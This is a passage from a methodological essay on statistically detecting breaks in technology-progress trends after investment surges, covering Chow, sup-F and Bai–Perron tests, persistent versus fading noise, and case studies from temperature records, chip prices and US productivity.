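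Other choices mainly affect the newest models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the time horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to about 7, or by 0.74 doublings, but changed the time horizons of most other models by only 5–10%. The newest models are at the end of the trend line, where a single point can strongly affect the slope.

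A measure can also fail because the market changes. The official American price index for microprocessors tracks the price of each chip model over time, which worked as long as Intel cut the prices of older chips when better ones arrived. According to Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope*, after 2006 Intel kept the price of each chip almost unchanged over its life. Buyers still got more performance for their money from each new model, but the index barely fell. In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel attribute the apparent slowdown to this change in pricing. Their own index, based on measured performance, kept falling rapidly.

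Joins between data sources need the same attention. The microprocessor price series that shows a break in 1994 uses Federal Reserve data from 1992 onwards and a commercial supplier's data before that. The join probably did not cause the break, because it comes two years earlier and line widths also began to shrink faster in the 1990s. However, the date of that change is uncertain, since the industry's technology roadmap first put it in the mid-1990s and the 2005 edition moved it to 1998.

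### What to fix before looking at the data

An analyst who makes these choices after seeing the chart can create or remove a break without meaning to. It is safer to write down the following beforehand:

- The dates of the surge, taken from spending records, and the years that the series must cover on either side.
- The performance measure, preferably a physical one. If only prices are available, the plan should include data on margins and costs.
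- The main scale, and one or two alternatives on which the result also has to hold.
- Which products enter the series, and what value it takes between records.
- One version of the measuring instrument for the whole period. Where this is impossible, list the date of every change and measure some products with both versions, so that the two parts can be joined.
- Which version of the series will supply the main result, with a commitment to publish the others even if they disagree.

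## Fitting and testing for a break in the trend

Once the series is fixed, the analyst can fit a trend that is free to change at one date:

y = a + b·t + c·D + d·(t − T)·D + error

Here y is performance in doublings, t is the year and T is the break date. D is a switch that equals 0 before the break date and 1 after it. Before the break, the equation reduces to the line a + b·t, so b is the old rate of improvement in doublings a year. After the break, c moves the line up or down and d changes its slope. (In the first section's formula for a surge, c stood for a change of slope. From here on it is a change of level.)

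The coefficient c therefore measures a level shift, and d measures a rate change. The fitted coefficients are those that minimize the sum of the squared errors, here called the misfit.

### Jump fits and hinge fits

An analyst can also drop d, which leaves a pure jump, or drop c, which leaves a hinge (the "join" of the first section). The choice matters because a hinge can fit a jump in the data only by changing its slopes.

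Suppose a technology grows by 0.5 doublings a year for 20 years, apart from a sudden gain of 2 doublings between years 15 and 16. A fit with a jump recovers this exactly. The best-fitting hinge bends in year 13, two years before the jump, and its slope rises from 0.50 to 0.86. An analyst who looked only at the hinge would report that the doubling time had fallen from 24 months to 14. If the same gain comes between years 5 and 6 instead, the best-fitting hinge has a slope of 0.86 until year 8 and 0.50 afterwards, so the jump looks like a slowdown.

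Allowing a jump where there is none causes a different error, because it makes a difference in slopes easier to get by chance. The best-documented example comes from climate research, where scientists fit the same equation to global temperatures and have argued for years about whether warming slowed after 2000 or sped up after 2010. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, fitted two unconnected lines to a British temperature series, with a break in 2001. The second line was much flatter, and a simple comparison of the slopes suggested a real slowdown. But the second line could also start at a different height, and a test that allowed for both changes gave a p-value of 0.06, meaning that steady warming would produce a break at least this large about 6% of the time. When they forced the lines to meet, none of five temperature series showed a change of slope even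 at the 80% confidence level.

Rahmstorf and colleagues could justify the hinge on physical grounds, since the Earth's average temperature does not jump from one year to the next. Technologies sometimes do, for example when a new design replaces an old one. But investment surges usually act gradually, so a hinge is the natural first choice, and the fit with both terms is a useful check. If c is well away from zero in that fit, the hinge's slopes are not reliable.

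### Testing at a date known in advance

A fit with a break always has a smaller misfit than a straight line, because it has more freedom. The Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, asks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. It compares the misfit of the straight line, S₀, with the misfit of the broken line, S₁:

F = [(S₀ − S₁)/k] / [S₁/(n − m)]

where n is the number of data points, m the number of coefficients in the broken fit and k the number of these that the break added. A hinge adds one and the full equation adds two. Without a break, F is usually near 1. For one added coefficient and a long series, it exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. With ten data points the threshold is 5.59. For a single coefficient, F is the square of the familiar t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, so 3.84 corresponds to a t of 1.96.

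These thresholds hold only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the performance data, which spending records can make possible. But a significant result does not confirm the date, because a wrong date near a real break often passes too. Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, simulated 200 data points in which a slope tripled exactly halfway through. The Chow test gave an F of 374 at the true date. The F was 11 when he placed the break a quarter of the way through and 18 when he placed it at three-quarters, both still far above the threshold.

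### The price of searching for the date

Analysts often pick a break date because the chart seems to bend there. That amounts to trying every date and keeping the best, and some date will nearly always look like a break. Rahmstorf and colleagues calculated this effect for 2001 to 2014, when warming was unusually slow in the British series. If the old trend had continued, a 14-year period chosen at random would have had less than a 2% chance of such a low slope, but the chance that at least one 14-year period since 1972 would have had one was 31%.

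The remedy is to calculate F at every candidate date, take the largest value and compare it with a higher threshold. This is called the sup-F test or Quandt test. The economist Richard Quandt proposed the statistic in 1960, and Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, worked out its distribution for a wide class of models. In the 1993 table, the 5% threshold for one coefficient was 8.85. Andrews (2003), in a correction under the same title, fixed faulty entries for eight coefficients and recalculated the others with ten times as many simulations, which lowered the one-coefficient threshold to 8.68.

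The table below gives corrected values for several search ranges. For two coefficients, the numbers apply to 2·F.

| Dates considered | One coefficient | Two coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| One date, fixed in advance | 3.84 | 5.99 |
| Middle 20% of the series | 6.40 | 9.13 |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 | 11.72 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 | 12.80 |

Searching the middle 70% of the sample for a break raises the threshold for t from 1.96 to 2.95, so a break has to be about 50% larger to count as significant. Even a narrow search causes much of this increase. An analyst who knows from the accounts that spending took off within a certain few years can search only those years and face a lower threshold, but it stays at 1.96 only if the date is fixed in advance.

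Andrews's values are a rough guide when the series has a trend, because his derivation assumes that the explanatory variables do not trend, and time does. Doornik (2022), in *Testing for Breaks in Trends with an Application to Fertility*, checked the standard tables on simulated series of 1,000 points without any break. In trending series, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them 1.5% of the time for hinges and 12.7% for jumps. The tables can also mislead when the series is short. Hansen (2012), in his lecture notes *Structural Breaks*, obtained a p-value of 0.008 from the tables for a break in American economic growth since 1960. When he simulated the threshold for his own data, the p-value rose to 0.106 and the break was no longer significant, even though he had about 200 quarterly observations.

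Simulation is straightforward and suits technology series better than any table of critical values. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *Is a Recent Surge in Global Warming Detectable?*, used it to test for a hinge in 54 yearly temperatures from 1970 to 2023. They fitted a line without a break, then generated 100,000 artificial series with the same slope and the same kind of scatter. In each one they searched for the hinge with the largest t-statistic, positive or negative. The largest t exceeded 3.11 in 5% of the artificial series, so they used 3.11 as the threshold. For a date known in advance, the threshold would have been 2.01. The best hinge in the real data was in 2012, after which warming was 53% faster, but its t was only 1.53, below both thresholds.

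A non-significant result from such a test is weak evidence that the trend held steady. Triacca and Pasini (2026), in *Recent Structural Breaks in Global Temperature Series*, ran the Quandt test on five monthly series from which other researchers had removed the effects of volcanoes, El Niño and the sun. All five showed a clear break in 2013 or 2014, with warming about twice as fast afterwards. In the unadjusted series the estimated dates were similar, but only one of the five breaks was significant at the 5% level. Natural fluctuations had probably hidden a real change in trend in the other four.

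### Why the ends of the series are left out

The usual rule is to search for a break only in the middle 70% of the data. A line fits any two points perfectly, so a break that leaves only two or three points on one side can produce a very large F from scatter alone. Including such dates in the search also raises the threshold for every other date.

The rule excludes the dates that matter most for a recent surge. In a series of 20 yearly points, it excludes a break that only the last two years could reveal. *End-of-Sample Instability Tests* (Andrews, 2003) presents a test for this situation, which works even when the suspect period contains a single observation. As Hansen explains it, the analyst measures how badly the old trend fits the last few points, then does the same for every earlier run of equal length. The last run is suspicious if the trend fits almost no earlier run as badly.

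This test makes no assumptions about the shape of the errors, but it needs a long history. Eleven earlier years contain only ten runs of two years. The last two years would fit worse than all ten about one time in eleven by chance alone, so even that result would not be significant at the 5% level.

### How precisely the data date a break

The natural estimate of the break date is the one with the smallest misfit. Its uncertainty depends on the size of the break relative to the scatter. For a jump of c between two flat levels, with independent errors of standard deviation σ, a formula by the economist Jushan Bai gives a 95% confidence interval of about

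± 11·σ²/c² observations

With yearly data and a scatter of 0.2 doublings (about 15%), the interval for the date of a one-doubling jump is less than half a year either way. Halving the jump quadruples the interval, so for a jump of half a doubling it is almost two years either way.

*Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) reports that when breaks are small, the formula's intervals contain the true date less often than they should. An alternative by Elliott and Müller has the right coverage but can produce intervals as long as the whole series. The doubtful break in American growth can hardly be dated from the data, because these two reputable methods disagree so much. Hansen's best estimate of the date was late 1980. Bai's method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982, while the alternative gave one from 1981 to 2011, which excludes Hansen's estimate.

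Hinges are harder to date than jumps, because the old and new trend lines stay close together for some time after the slope changes. The best-established hinge in the temperature record is the start of modern warming. Even with more than a century of data, Rahmstorf and colleagues date it in NASA's series to about 1969 with a 95% range from 1964 to 1975. Casini and Perron warn that the usual approximation for such intervals works poorly when the slope of a trend changes. An analyst with 15 yearly points is therefore unlikely to be able to date the start of a surge to within a year or two from performance data, which is another reason to take the date from the spending record.

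### A surge that ends needs two breaks

A temporary speed-up has a start and an end, and therefore three segments. With hinges at both dates, the equation becomes

y = a + b·t + d₁·(t − T₁)·D₁ + d₂·(t − T₂)·D₂ + error

where T₁ is the start of the surge, T₂ its end, and each switch turns on at its own date. The lasting rate change is d₁ + d₂. If that sum is zero, the surge leaves a level shift of d₁·(T₂ − T₁). In the running example, where growth doubles for four years and then falls back to 0.5 doublings a year, d₁ is 0.5, d₂ is −0.5 and the level shift is 2 doublings.

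Suppose yearly data for this technology begin six years before the surge, which runs from year 0 to year 4. The table shows what happens when a model has too few breaks. It gives the best fits to noise-free data when the series ends in year 3, during the surge, and when it ends two and ten years after the surge. Slopes are in doublings per year and jumps are in doublings.

| Last year of data | One hinge | One break with jump and slope | Two hinges |
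|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | Slope 0.50, then 1.00 from year 0 | The same, with no jump | No second bend to find |
| Year 6 | Slope 0.48, then 0.84 from year −1 | Slope 0.50, then 0.81 after a jump of 0.4 in year 0 | Slopes 0.50, 1.00, 0.50 |
| Year 14 | Slope 0.71, then 0.51 from year 6 | Slope 0.59, then 0.52 after a jump of 1.3 in year 2 | Slopes 0.50, 1.00, 0.50 |

A fit with one hinge first shows a doubling of the rate, then a smaller but apparently lasting speed-up, and finally a slowdown. The slowdown appears because a single hinge cannot follow a line that bends up and then down. The best fit averages the old trend and the surge into one steep line and bends where that line meets the new trend. Fixing the hinge at the true start of the surge, year 0, does not help. With all the data up to year 14, the slopes are then 0.67 before the hinge and 0.63 after, so the fit shows almost no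 sign of the surge.

Fitting one break with a jump gives a better result ten years after the surge, when it correctly indicates a level shift with little change in the rate. But it estimates the shift at 1.3 doublings instead of 2, because the line before the break includes two years of the surge and is therefore too steep. Two years after the surge, the fit still indicates a rate change.

Two hinges fit the clean data exactly as soon as the second bend has appeared. Real measurements are noisy, which makes the earliest conclusions much less reliable. Suppose the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.2 doublings, and the analyst takes both dates from the spending record. In year 3, the upward bend is on average five standard errors from zero, so almost any test will detect it. That result is correct, but it shows only that growth has been faster since year 0.

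In year 6, the downward bend averages 3.1 standard errors, which usually exceeds the threshold of 2.26 for dates fixed in advance. If the analyst has to search for the date, the threshold is probably above 3, and the test will miss the end of the surge about half the time. Even with known dates, the 95% confidence interval for the final slope runs on average from 0.22 to 0.78, which rules out growth continuing at 1.0 but not a final rate of 0.25 or 0.75. By year 14, the interval has narrowed to between 0.46 and 0.54, and the conclusion that there was a level shift is reliable, provided that the errors do not persist from one year to the next.

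### Finding several breaks: the Bai–Perron procedure

When neither the dates nor the number of breaks is known, the standard method is a procedure by Bai and the econometrician Pierre Perron. For each number of breaks, a computer finds the dates that give the smallest total misfit, subject to a minimum distance between breaks. The analyst then tests for one break against none. If the result is significant, the analyst splits the series at the best-fitting date and tests each piece for another break, using a higher threshold because testing several pieces raises the chance of a false alarm. The process stops when no piece contains another significant break.

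Some software saves time by finding the first break date, fixing it, and then searching for the next. This works for jumps between flat levels, where the best single date tends to fall on one of the true breaks. Casini and Perron note that it fails for breaks in a linear trend. The hinge in year 6 of the example shows why, since it matches neither the start nor the end of the surge. The analyst should instead re-estimate all the dates each time a break is added. Doornik also found that the original Bai–Perron algorithm cannot handle pure hinges, because the way it divides the data lets the level jump as well. With 20 points, a computer can avoid this problem by trying every pair of dates, which takes only a moment.

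The one-against-none test can also stop the process too early. An upward bend and a later downward bend partly cancel, so a single break may improve the fit very little. When a surge is known to have ended, a better option, described in Hansen's lectures, is to test no breaks directly against two.

The choice of test also affects how many breaks are found. Doornik simulated series of 60 points with two upward bends and independent errors. His own test found the second break in 98% of the samples, while a rival test found it in only 14%. With 120 points, the rival did as well. Most technology series have far fewer than 60 points, so when a test finds only one break, the series is often too short to show a second. Kejriwal and Perron's *A sequential procedure to determine the number of breaks in trend* adapts the step-by-step method to trends with errors that may persist over time.

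### Choosing between fits

Significance tests reject the simpler fit only when the evidence against it is strong, so with 10 to 20 points they usually lead to too few breaks. During a surge, the analyst finds one upward bend. In the first years afterwards, a second bend is often not statistically significant, so the analyst keeps the one-hinge fit, in which the rate change appears lasting. "No significant second break" can then be mistaken for evidence that the faster pace has continued, although the data may fit a return to the old pace just as well. The confidence interval for d₁ + d₂ is better to report because it shows which lasting rate changes remain possible.

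The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) treats all the fits alike and gives each a score:

BIC = n·ln(S/n) + p·ln(n)

Here S is the misfit and p is the number of quantities estimated from the data. The first term is lower for a closer fit, the second penalises complexity, and the model with the lowest score is preferred. Beaulieu and colleagues count each break date as an estimated quantity, so a hinge adds two to p and a break with both a jump and a change of slope adds three. In the example with a scatter of 0.2 doublings, BIC typically selects the correct number of hinges, which is one in year 3 and two in years 6 and 14.

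BIC errs in the other direction, towards too many breaks, because its penalty is mild in short series. With ten points, it selects a hinge over a straight line once the hinge's t-statistic exceeds 2.0, whereas a 5% test would require 2.4 even for a date fixed in advance. With 20 points, the BIC threshold rises to about 2.4, still well below the threshold for a test that searches for the date. An analyst who uses BIC to choose freely among dates and shapes in a series this short will often find a bend in pure noise.

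The fairest way to compare the models seems to be to fit each one to the early part of the series and check which comes closer to the rest, though the winner can depend on how far ahead they forecast. Suppose an analyst fits two models to the clean example up to year 3, a hinge at year 0 and a single straight line. For year 4, the hinge is exactly right and the line is 0.9 doublings too low. For year 6, the hinge is 1.0 doubling too high and the line is 0.7 too low. For year 14, the hinge is 5 doublings too high and the line is only 0.5 too high. The straight line describes every period poorly, but it gives the better long-range forecast because it happens to average the surge with the years before it.

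The test is also less likely to detect a break that falls inside the data used for fitting. In Zivot's 200-point example, the test statistic from the prediction errors was 9.1 when the fitted data ended exactly at the break. It dropped to 2.1 when the fitted data included another 50 points, because the fitted trend already included some of the new slope. In a series of 13 points, holding back four for the test also leaves only nine for estimating three segments.

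For a short series, the break dates should come from the spending record, and the main fit should use three segments from the start, whether or not the second break is significant. The fits with one break and with none should appear beside it so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the choice of model.

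## How random noise limits the verdict, and how many years it takes

Errors that persist from one year to the next can make a break much harder to confirm, so the number of years an analyst has to wait depends on whether random shocks last. In the example with a four-year surge and a scatter of 0.2 doublings, ten years of later data put the final growth rate between 0.46 and 0.54 doublings a year if each year's error is independent of the one before. If each year instead brings a lasting random gain or loss of about 0.2 doublings, the interval is about three times as wide, from 0.37 to 0.63.

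### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

Suppose a technology normally grows by 0.5 doublings a year, and a lucky year leaves it one doubling above its trend. In a trend-stationary series, which fluctuates around a fixed line, growth is then slower than usual until the series is back on the line. In a random walk with drift, the technology grows from its new level at 0.5 doublings a year on average (the "drift"), with no tendency to return to the old line.

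One equation covers both cases. If u is the distance from the trend line in a given year, then

u this year = α·(u last year) + new shock

With α = 0, each shock is gone after a year. With α = 0.5, half of it remains after one year and an eighth after three. With α = 1, all of it remains forever, and the series is a random walk. Economists say such a series has a unit root. Values just below 1 are hard to tell from 1 in a short series. With α = 0.9, for example, half of a shock remains after six and a half years.

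Technology series probably contain both temporary and lasting shocks. An unlucky benchmark run or a product that ships three months late distorts only one measurement. A chance discovery also affects later measurements, because engineers keep building on it. Shortages that raise prices for two or three years fall in between.

Lasting shocks can look like changes in trend. If yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, average growth in two successive five-year periods will differ by more than 0.3 doublings a year about a third of the time, even if the underlying rate never changes. Kejriwal and Lopez (2011), in *Unit Roots, Level Shifts and Trend Breaks in Per Capita Output*, describe a level shift in a random walk as a temporary change in drift and a rate change as a permanent one. A single large shock also leaves a level shift, so we cannot tell from the series alone whether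 investment or chance caused it.

### The circular problem

The break regression fits lines to the level of performance, which suits a trend-stationary series but gives far too many false alarms on a random walk. With ten yearly points from a random walk, the usual formula makes the standard error of a fitted slope about 3.5 times too small, because it assumes that each year's error is independent when each shock in fact carries over into later years.

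If the trend follows a random walk, the right test compares average yearly growth before and after the break. If the shocks fade, that comparison wastes information. A measurement that is too high makes growth look too fast in one year and too slow in the next, and a test that treats the two growth rates as independent counts the same error twice. With ten years of data before a surge and five after, using this test can lower the expected t-statistic from 3.0 to 1.3.

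A reliable test for a break requires knowing the type of noise, which is hard to test reliably without knowing whether there was a break. The standard test for the type of noise, by David Dickey and Wayne Fuller, fits a straight line and checks whether deviations from it tend to shrink. If the true trend bends upwards, the series starts above the fitted line, spends years below it and ends above it again. These long deviations look like lasting shocks even if the real shocks fade within a year.

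*Rethinking Nonstationarity in Time Series* (Abdikhadir and Chong, 2025) summarises the long dispute that this problem led to in economics. In 1982, Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser concluded that most of the major American economic series they tested were random walks. In 1989, Pierre Perron tested the same series but allowed for breaks at the stock market crash of 1929 and the oil crisis of 1973, and he found that many of them fluctuated around a fixed trend.

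Perron treated the break dates as known. Banerjee, Lumsdaine and Stock (1992) object in *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit-Root and Trend-Break Hypotheses* that economists suspected a break in 1973 because they knew that slow growth had followed. Their tests therefore search for the date and use significance thresholds adjusted for the search. Of seven large economies, only Japan showed significant evidence in these tests for a broken trend with shocks that fade. In three of the seven, output looked like a random walk whose drift fell in the early 1970s, so a rate change and lasting shocks can occur together.

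Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews published a related test in the same year, and it became a standard tool. Their test allows for a break only in series whose shocks fade. If the series is actually a random walk whose drift changes, the test can therefore reject the random walk, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that shocks fade. Allowing for more breaks makes random walks harder to distinguish from series whose shocks fade, because a random walk is equivalent to a fixed trend that shifts every year.

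Forecasting results have not settled the dispute either. Abdikhadir and Chong favour fixed trends with a few breaks, and their model forecast the monthly series from a large forecasting competition about as accurately as leading models in which shocks have lasting effects.

### Tests that work with either kind of noise

A robust test has the same threshold, at least in long series, whether shocks fade or last. Timothy Vogelsang developed an early version. Harvey, Leybourne and Taylor (2009) calculate two t-statistics for a change of slope, t₀ from levels and t₁ from growth rates, and combine them:

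t = w·t₀ + m·(1 − w)·t₁

The weight w comes from the data. It is close to 1 if the deviations seem to fade and close to 0 if they seem to last. The constant m makes the threshold the same in both cases.

Perron and Tomoyoshi Yabu instead estimate α and subtract α times last year's value from this year's before testing for a break. This leaves the level if α = 0 and the yearly growth if α = 1. Estimates of α tend to be slightly off when α is really 1, so they set the estimate to exactly 1 if it lies within 1/√n of 1, where n is the number of observations. The cut-off is about 0.91 with 137 yearly observations and about 0.74 with 15. With 15 observations, the test therefore treats shocks as permanent even if they seem to lose a quarter of their size every year.

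The Perron–Yabu slope test and the test by Harvey and colleagues both allow the level to jump while they look for a change of slope, which makes a false alarm from a level shift less likely. Kejriwal and Lopez simulated random walks of 150 observations with a large level shift but no rate change. A test for either kind of change found a break in about 60% of the samples, which an analyst could easily mistake for evidence of a new growth rate. The Perron–Yabu test gave a false alarm in 9–12% of the samples and the Harvey test in 16–20%. These rates are still well above the intended 5%, and few technology series have anything like 150 observations.

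The best way to date a break also depends on the type of noise. In the same simulations, dating it from growth rates instead of levels reduced the average squared error by 60% or more when shocks lasted, but dating it from levels was more accurate when they faded.

### Growth shifts and level shifts in 19 countries

Kejriwal and Lopez used these methods to sort the income records of 19 OECD countries from 1870 to 2006. They first tested for changes in the growth rate. Where they found none, they tested for level shifts.

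| Pattern in income per person | Countries |
|---|---|
| One change in growth rate | Finland, Norway, Portugal, Spain, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| Two changes in growth rate | Austria, Belgium, Germany, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand |
| Level shifts only | Australia, Denmark, United States |
| Plain trend | Canada |
| Unclear | France, Switzerland |

The results for France and Switzerland are unclear because the test for one break detected none, while the test for a second break gave strong evidence of change. This can happen when two breaks partly cancel each other out.

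Some cases in the "growth shift" group are not lasting speed-ups. Japan's income per person grew by 1.7% a year until 1944, 7.6% a year from then until 1973, and 2.2% a year afterwards. The confidence intervals for the first and last rates overlap almost completely, so the record is consistent with a temporary speed-up that lasted 29 years, part of which was recovery from the war. Counting breaks does not show whether the last rate differs from the first, which is the long-run question.

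Kejriwal and Lopez found no significant evidence of fading shocks in any of the 19 countries, even after allowing for breaks. David Papell and Ruxandra Prodan had found such evidence in most of 18 OECD countries using almost the same data. Kejriwal and Lopez attribute the difference mainly to the earlier tests, which assumed a set number of breaks and allowed breaks only in series whose shocks fade. Their result does not prove that the shocks last, because tests of whether shocks fade often miss those that fade slowly.

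If shocks last, growth rates remain uncertain even after more than a century. For the United States, the best estimate is constant growth of 2.2% a year, with level shifts in 1931 and 1945. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3% to 3.1%, or a doubling time of about 23 to 53 years.

### How many years are enough

Suppose an analyst has ten years of data before a surge and five after it, and leaves out the surge. The true growth rate has risen permanently by 0.5 doublings a year. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, a factor of about 1.4. The standard deviation describes the scatter of each measurement around the line in the trend-stationary case, and the size of each year's lasting shock in the random-walk case.

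For the trend-stationary series, the analyst fits a separate line to each period. With n yearly points and noise σ, the standard error of a slope is

σ / √(n·(n² − 1)/12)

This gives standard errors of 0.055 doublings a year for the ten earlier years and 0.158 for the five later ones. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.167. The expected t-statistic is 0.5/0.167, or about 3.0.

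For the random walk, the best estimate of the rate in each period is its average yearly growth, which has a standard error of σ/√n. This gives 0.158 before the surge and 0.224 after it, or 0.274 for the difference. The expected t-statistic is only about 1.8. With a rate change of d, n₁ years before the surge and n₂ after it, the general formula is

t = d / (σ·√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

The table gives expected t-statistics for the original change of 0.5 doublings a year and for a change half as large.

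| Years after the surge | Change of 0.5, fixed line | Change of 0.5, random walk | Change of 0.25, fixed line | Change of 0.25, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| No limit | 9.1 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 1.6 |

In the random-walk case, with ten years of data before the surge, a change of 0.5 takes about seven years to reach an expected t of 2, roughly the usual threshold. A change of 0.25 never reaches it. Even if the new rate were known exactly, the old rate would still be uncertain by 0.158, which limits the expected t to 0.25/0.158, or about 1.6. For a change of 0.25 to reach the threshold, the analyst needs at least 16 years of data from before the surge, however much comes after it. With 40 years before the surge, 27 years after it would be enough.

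Seven years is also optimistic for the larger change. If the expected t is 2, the actual t will fall below 2 about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the change requires an expected t of about 2.8, which takes five years if the shocks fade and 37 if they last. Estimating the noise from so few points raises the threshold slightly, and searching for the break date raises it much further.

The waiting time depends heavily on the size of the noise. If the random walk's yearly shocks are 0.2 doublings instead of 0.5, the larger change reaches an expected t of 2 in the first year and the smaller one in the fourth. An analyst should therefore estimate the noise from pre-surge years and calculate the waiting time before interpreting any test.

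Measuring a random walk more often does not make the estimate of its growth rate more precise, because its average growth depends only on the first value, the last value and the time between them. Monthly data for the five years after the surge would contain 60 smaller shocks, but the standard error of the yearly growth rate would still be 0.224. A longer span reduces the standard error, while extra points within the same span only help to estimate the size of the shocks and average out any measurement error.

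If the noise is independent scatter around a fixed line, monthly data reduces the standard error of the later slope by a factor of about 3.5. But monthly tests of the same product rarely provide twelve independent measurements a year, so the real gain is usually smaller.

Suppose instead that growth in the random-walk example is the same after the surge as before it. After five years, the 95% interval for the rate change is still about −0.54 to +0.54 doublings a year. If the old rate was 0.5, the data cannot rule out that the rate has doubled or that growth has stopped.

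### American productivity in the information-technology boom

American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, began to grow faster in the 1990s as companies invested heavily in computers and networks. *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (Kahn and Rich, 2006) estimated its trend growth at 2.9% a year until 1973, 1.3% from then until 1997, and 2.9% afterwards. Later data showed that the fast period had already ended in about 2004, which is also when the economist John Fernald dates the slowdown. Seven years of growth at 2.9% would have left productivity about 12% higher than growth at 1.3%, so the boom now looks like a temporary speed-up that left a modest level shift.

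Quarterly productivity growth, expressed as a yearly rate, has a standard deviation of nearly 4 percentage points. If the quarters are roughly independent, a rise of 1.6 points in average growth takes more than eight years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2, even with 24 years of slow growth for comparison. The boom ended before productivity figures alone could reliably confirm it. Kahn and Rich (2003) found that these figures did not provide enough evidence of a change in trend.

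To address this, they added workers' real pay and consumer spending, both measured per hour worked, because economic theory predicts that these share a long-run trend with productivity. They used total hours worked to separate the trend from the business cycle. Their model assumes that the economy switches between a high and a low growth rate, and it calculates the probability of each. To see what they could have known at the time, they ran the model on the data as first published.

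van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, reviews what other economists concluded during the same years. One of them was Bruce Hansen, whose work on dating breaks in durable-goods manufacturing appeared as *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (2001). The 2011 entries below come from Kahn and Rich (2011), in *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed*.

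| Date | What the evidence then supported |
|---|---|
| 1995 | Andrew Filardo's more reliable tests find no significant break. |
| 1998 | Growth is faster, but ordinary tests attribute this to the business cycle. The Kahn–Rich model would have given a first sign of a lasting change. |
| 1999 | The model would have been almost as confident of a speed-up as it was with hindsight in 2006. |
| 2000 | Professional forecasters sharply raise their long-run estimates. Robert Gordon still attributes much of the speed-up to the business cycle and computer manufacturing. |
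| 2001 | Hansen finds a significant break, in about 1994 or 1997 depending on the series. |
| 2003 | Gordon accepts the speed-up and sees a second one from 2000. |
| November 2006 | The slowdown is two years old, but the model gives it a probability of less than 5%. |
| August 2007 | After data revisions, the model gives a high probability of slow growth since 2004. |
| June 2011 | After strong growth in 2009, the probability of slow growth is about 40%. |
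| August 2011 | After further revisions, it is about 90%. |

In about 2000 or 2001, roughly halfway through the speed-up, most economists came to accept it as lasting. They had good evidence that growth was faster than before 1997, but it could not show how long that would continue. The slowdown then took about three years to appear in the model and seven to be confirmed.

Revisions to past data caused much of this delay. In 2007, the model's assessment changed mainly because statisticians had lowered their growth figures for the previous three years. In 2011, they again lowered three years of figures, by more than half a percentage point a year. Van Norden traces the effect on the model's estimate for the first quarter of 2006. In September 2006, the model gave a probability of under 10% that growth had been in the slow state that quarter. By December 2008, the probability was over 95%,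 and 15 months later it was under 60%.

The model could react within a few years partly because it assumed that only two growth rates were possible. Without this assumption, and with only the seven boom years for comparison, it would have taken almost 60 years of slow growth to reach an expected t of 2 from productivity data alone. If the only possible rates are 1.3% and 2.9%, about six years are enough, and adding the pay and spending data shortens the wait further. Van Norden calls it a strong assumption that any change must be a return to an earlier pattern. This assumption is even harder to defend after a technology's first investment surge, because there is no earlier surge from which to estimate the possible rates.

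Luca Benati instead let the American growth trend drift gradually. His 90% confidence interval for the latest trend rate was 1.6 percentage points wide, as large as the difference between the fast and slow rates in the Kahn–Rich model, and his estimates show no clear sign that the trend had changed. But the two-rate Kahn–Rich model has held up reasonably well since. In *The Highs and Lows of Productivity Growth* (2020), Foerster, Matthes and Seitelman also used a model that switches between high and low growth, and they also dated the start of the slow period to 2004.

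## Estimating the trend without the surge

The estimate that the information-technology boom left American productivity about 12% higher assumes that growth would otherwise have stayed at 1.3% a year. If it would have been 1.8%, the gain was only about 8%. Nobody can observe what the trend would have been without the boom, so an analyst has to estimate it from the technology's own past, from other technologies or from a model of what drives progress.

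"Without the surge" usually means that spending would have kept growing at its old rate, because most technologies need growing research input to stay on trend. A comparison with a world in which spending stopped growing would attribute part of the ordinary progress to the surge.

### Extending the old trend

The simplest method is to measure the growth rate before the surge and extend it from the last pre-surge value. In the running example, this gives a lead of 2 doublings over the projected trend at the end of the four-year surge.

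Farmer and Lafond give a formula for the uncertainty of such a forecast when the technology follows a random walk with drift. Each future year brings a lasting shock with variance σ², and over τ years these shocks add up to a variance of σ²·τ. The analyst has also estimated the old growth rate from only m yearly changes, which gives the rate a variance of σ²/m. Extending the trend for τ years multiplies an error in the rate by τ, and its variance by τ². The total is

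error variance = σ²·(τ + τ²/m)

The table applies this to a technology with yearly noise of 0.5 doublings and ten yearly changes before the surge. It gives the lead in doublings, with the number of standard errors in brackets.

| Years since the surge began | Standard error of the forecast | Lead if the old pace returns | Lead if the faster pace lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 2 (1.7) | 2 (1.7) |
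| 10 | 2.2 | 2 (0.9) | 5 (2.2) |
| 20 | 3.9 | 2 (0.5) | 10 (2.6) |

If progress returns to its old pace after the surge, the technology keeps its lead over the trend without the surge, but the lead becomes harder to detect because estimates of that trend grow less certain over time. A level shift is therefore easiest to measure soon after the surge, when it still looks the same as a rate change. Measuring early also misses any gains from the investment that arrive late.

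Even at the end of the surge, the lead in this example is not statistically significant. The analyst estimated the noise from only ten changes, so a 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. The forecast for year 4 is 2 doublings, with an interval from −0.7 to 4.7, which includes the observed 4.

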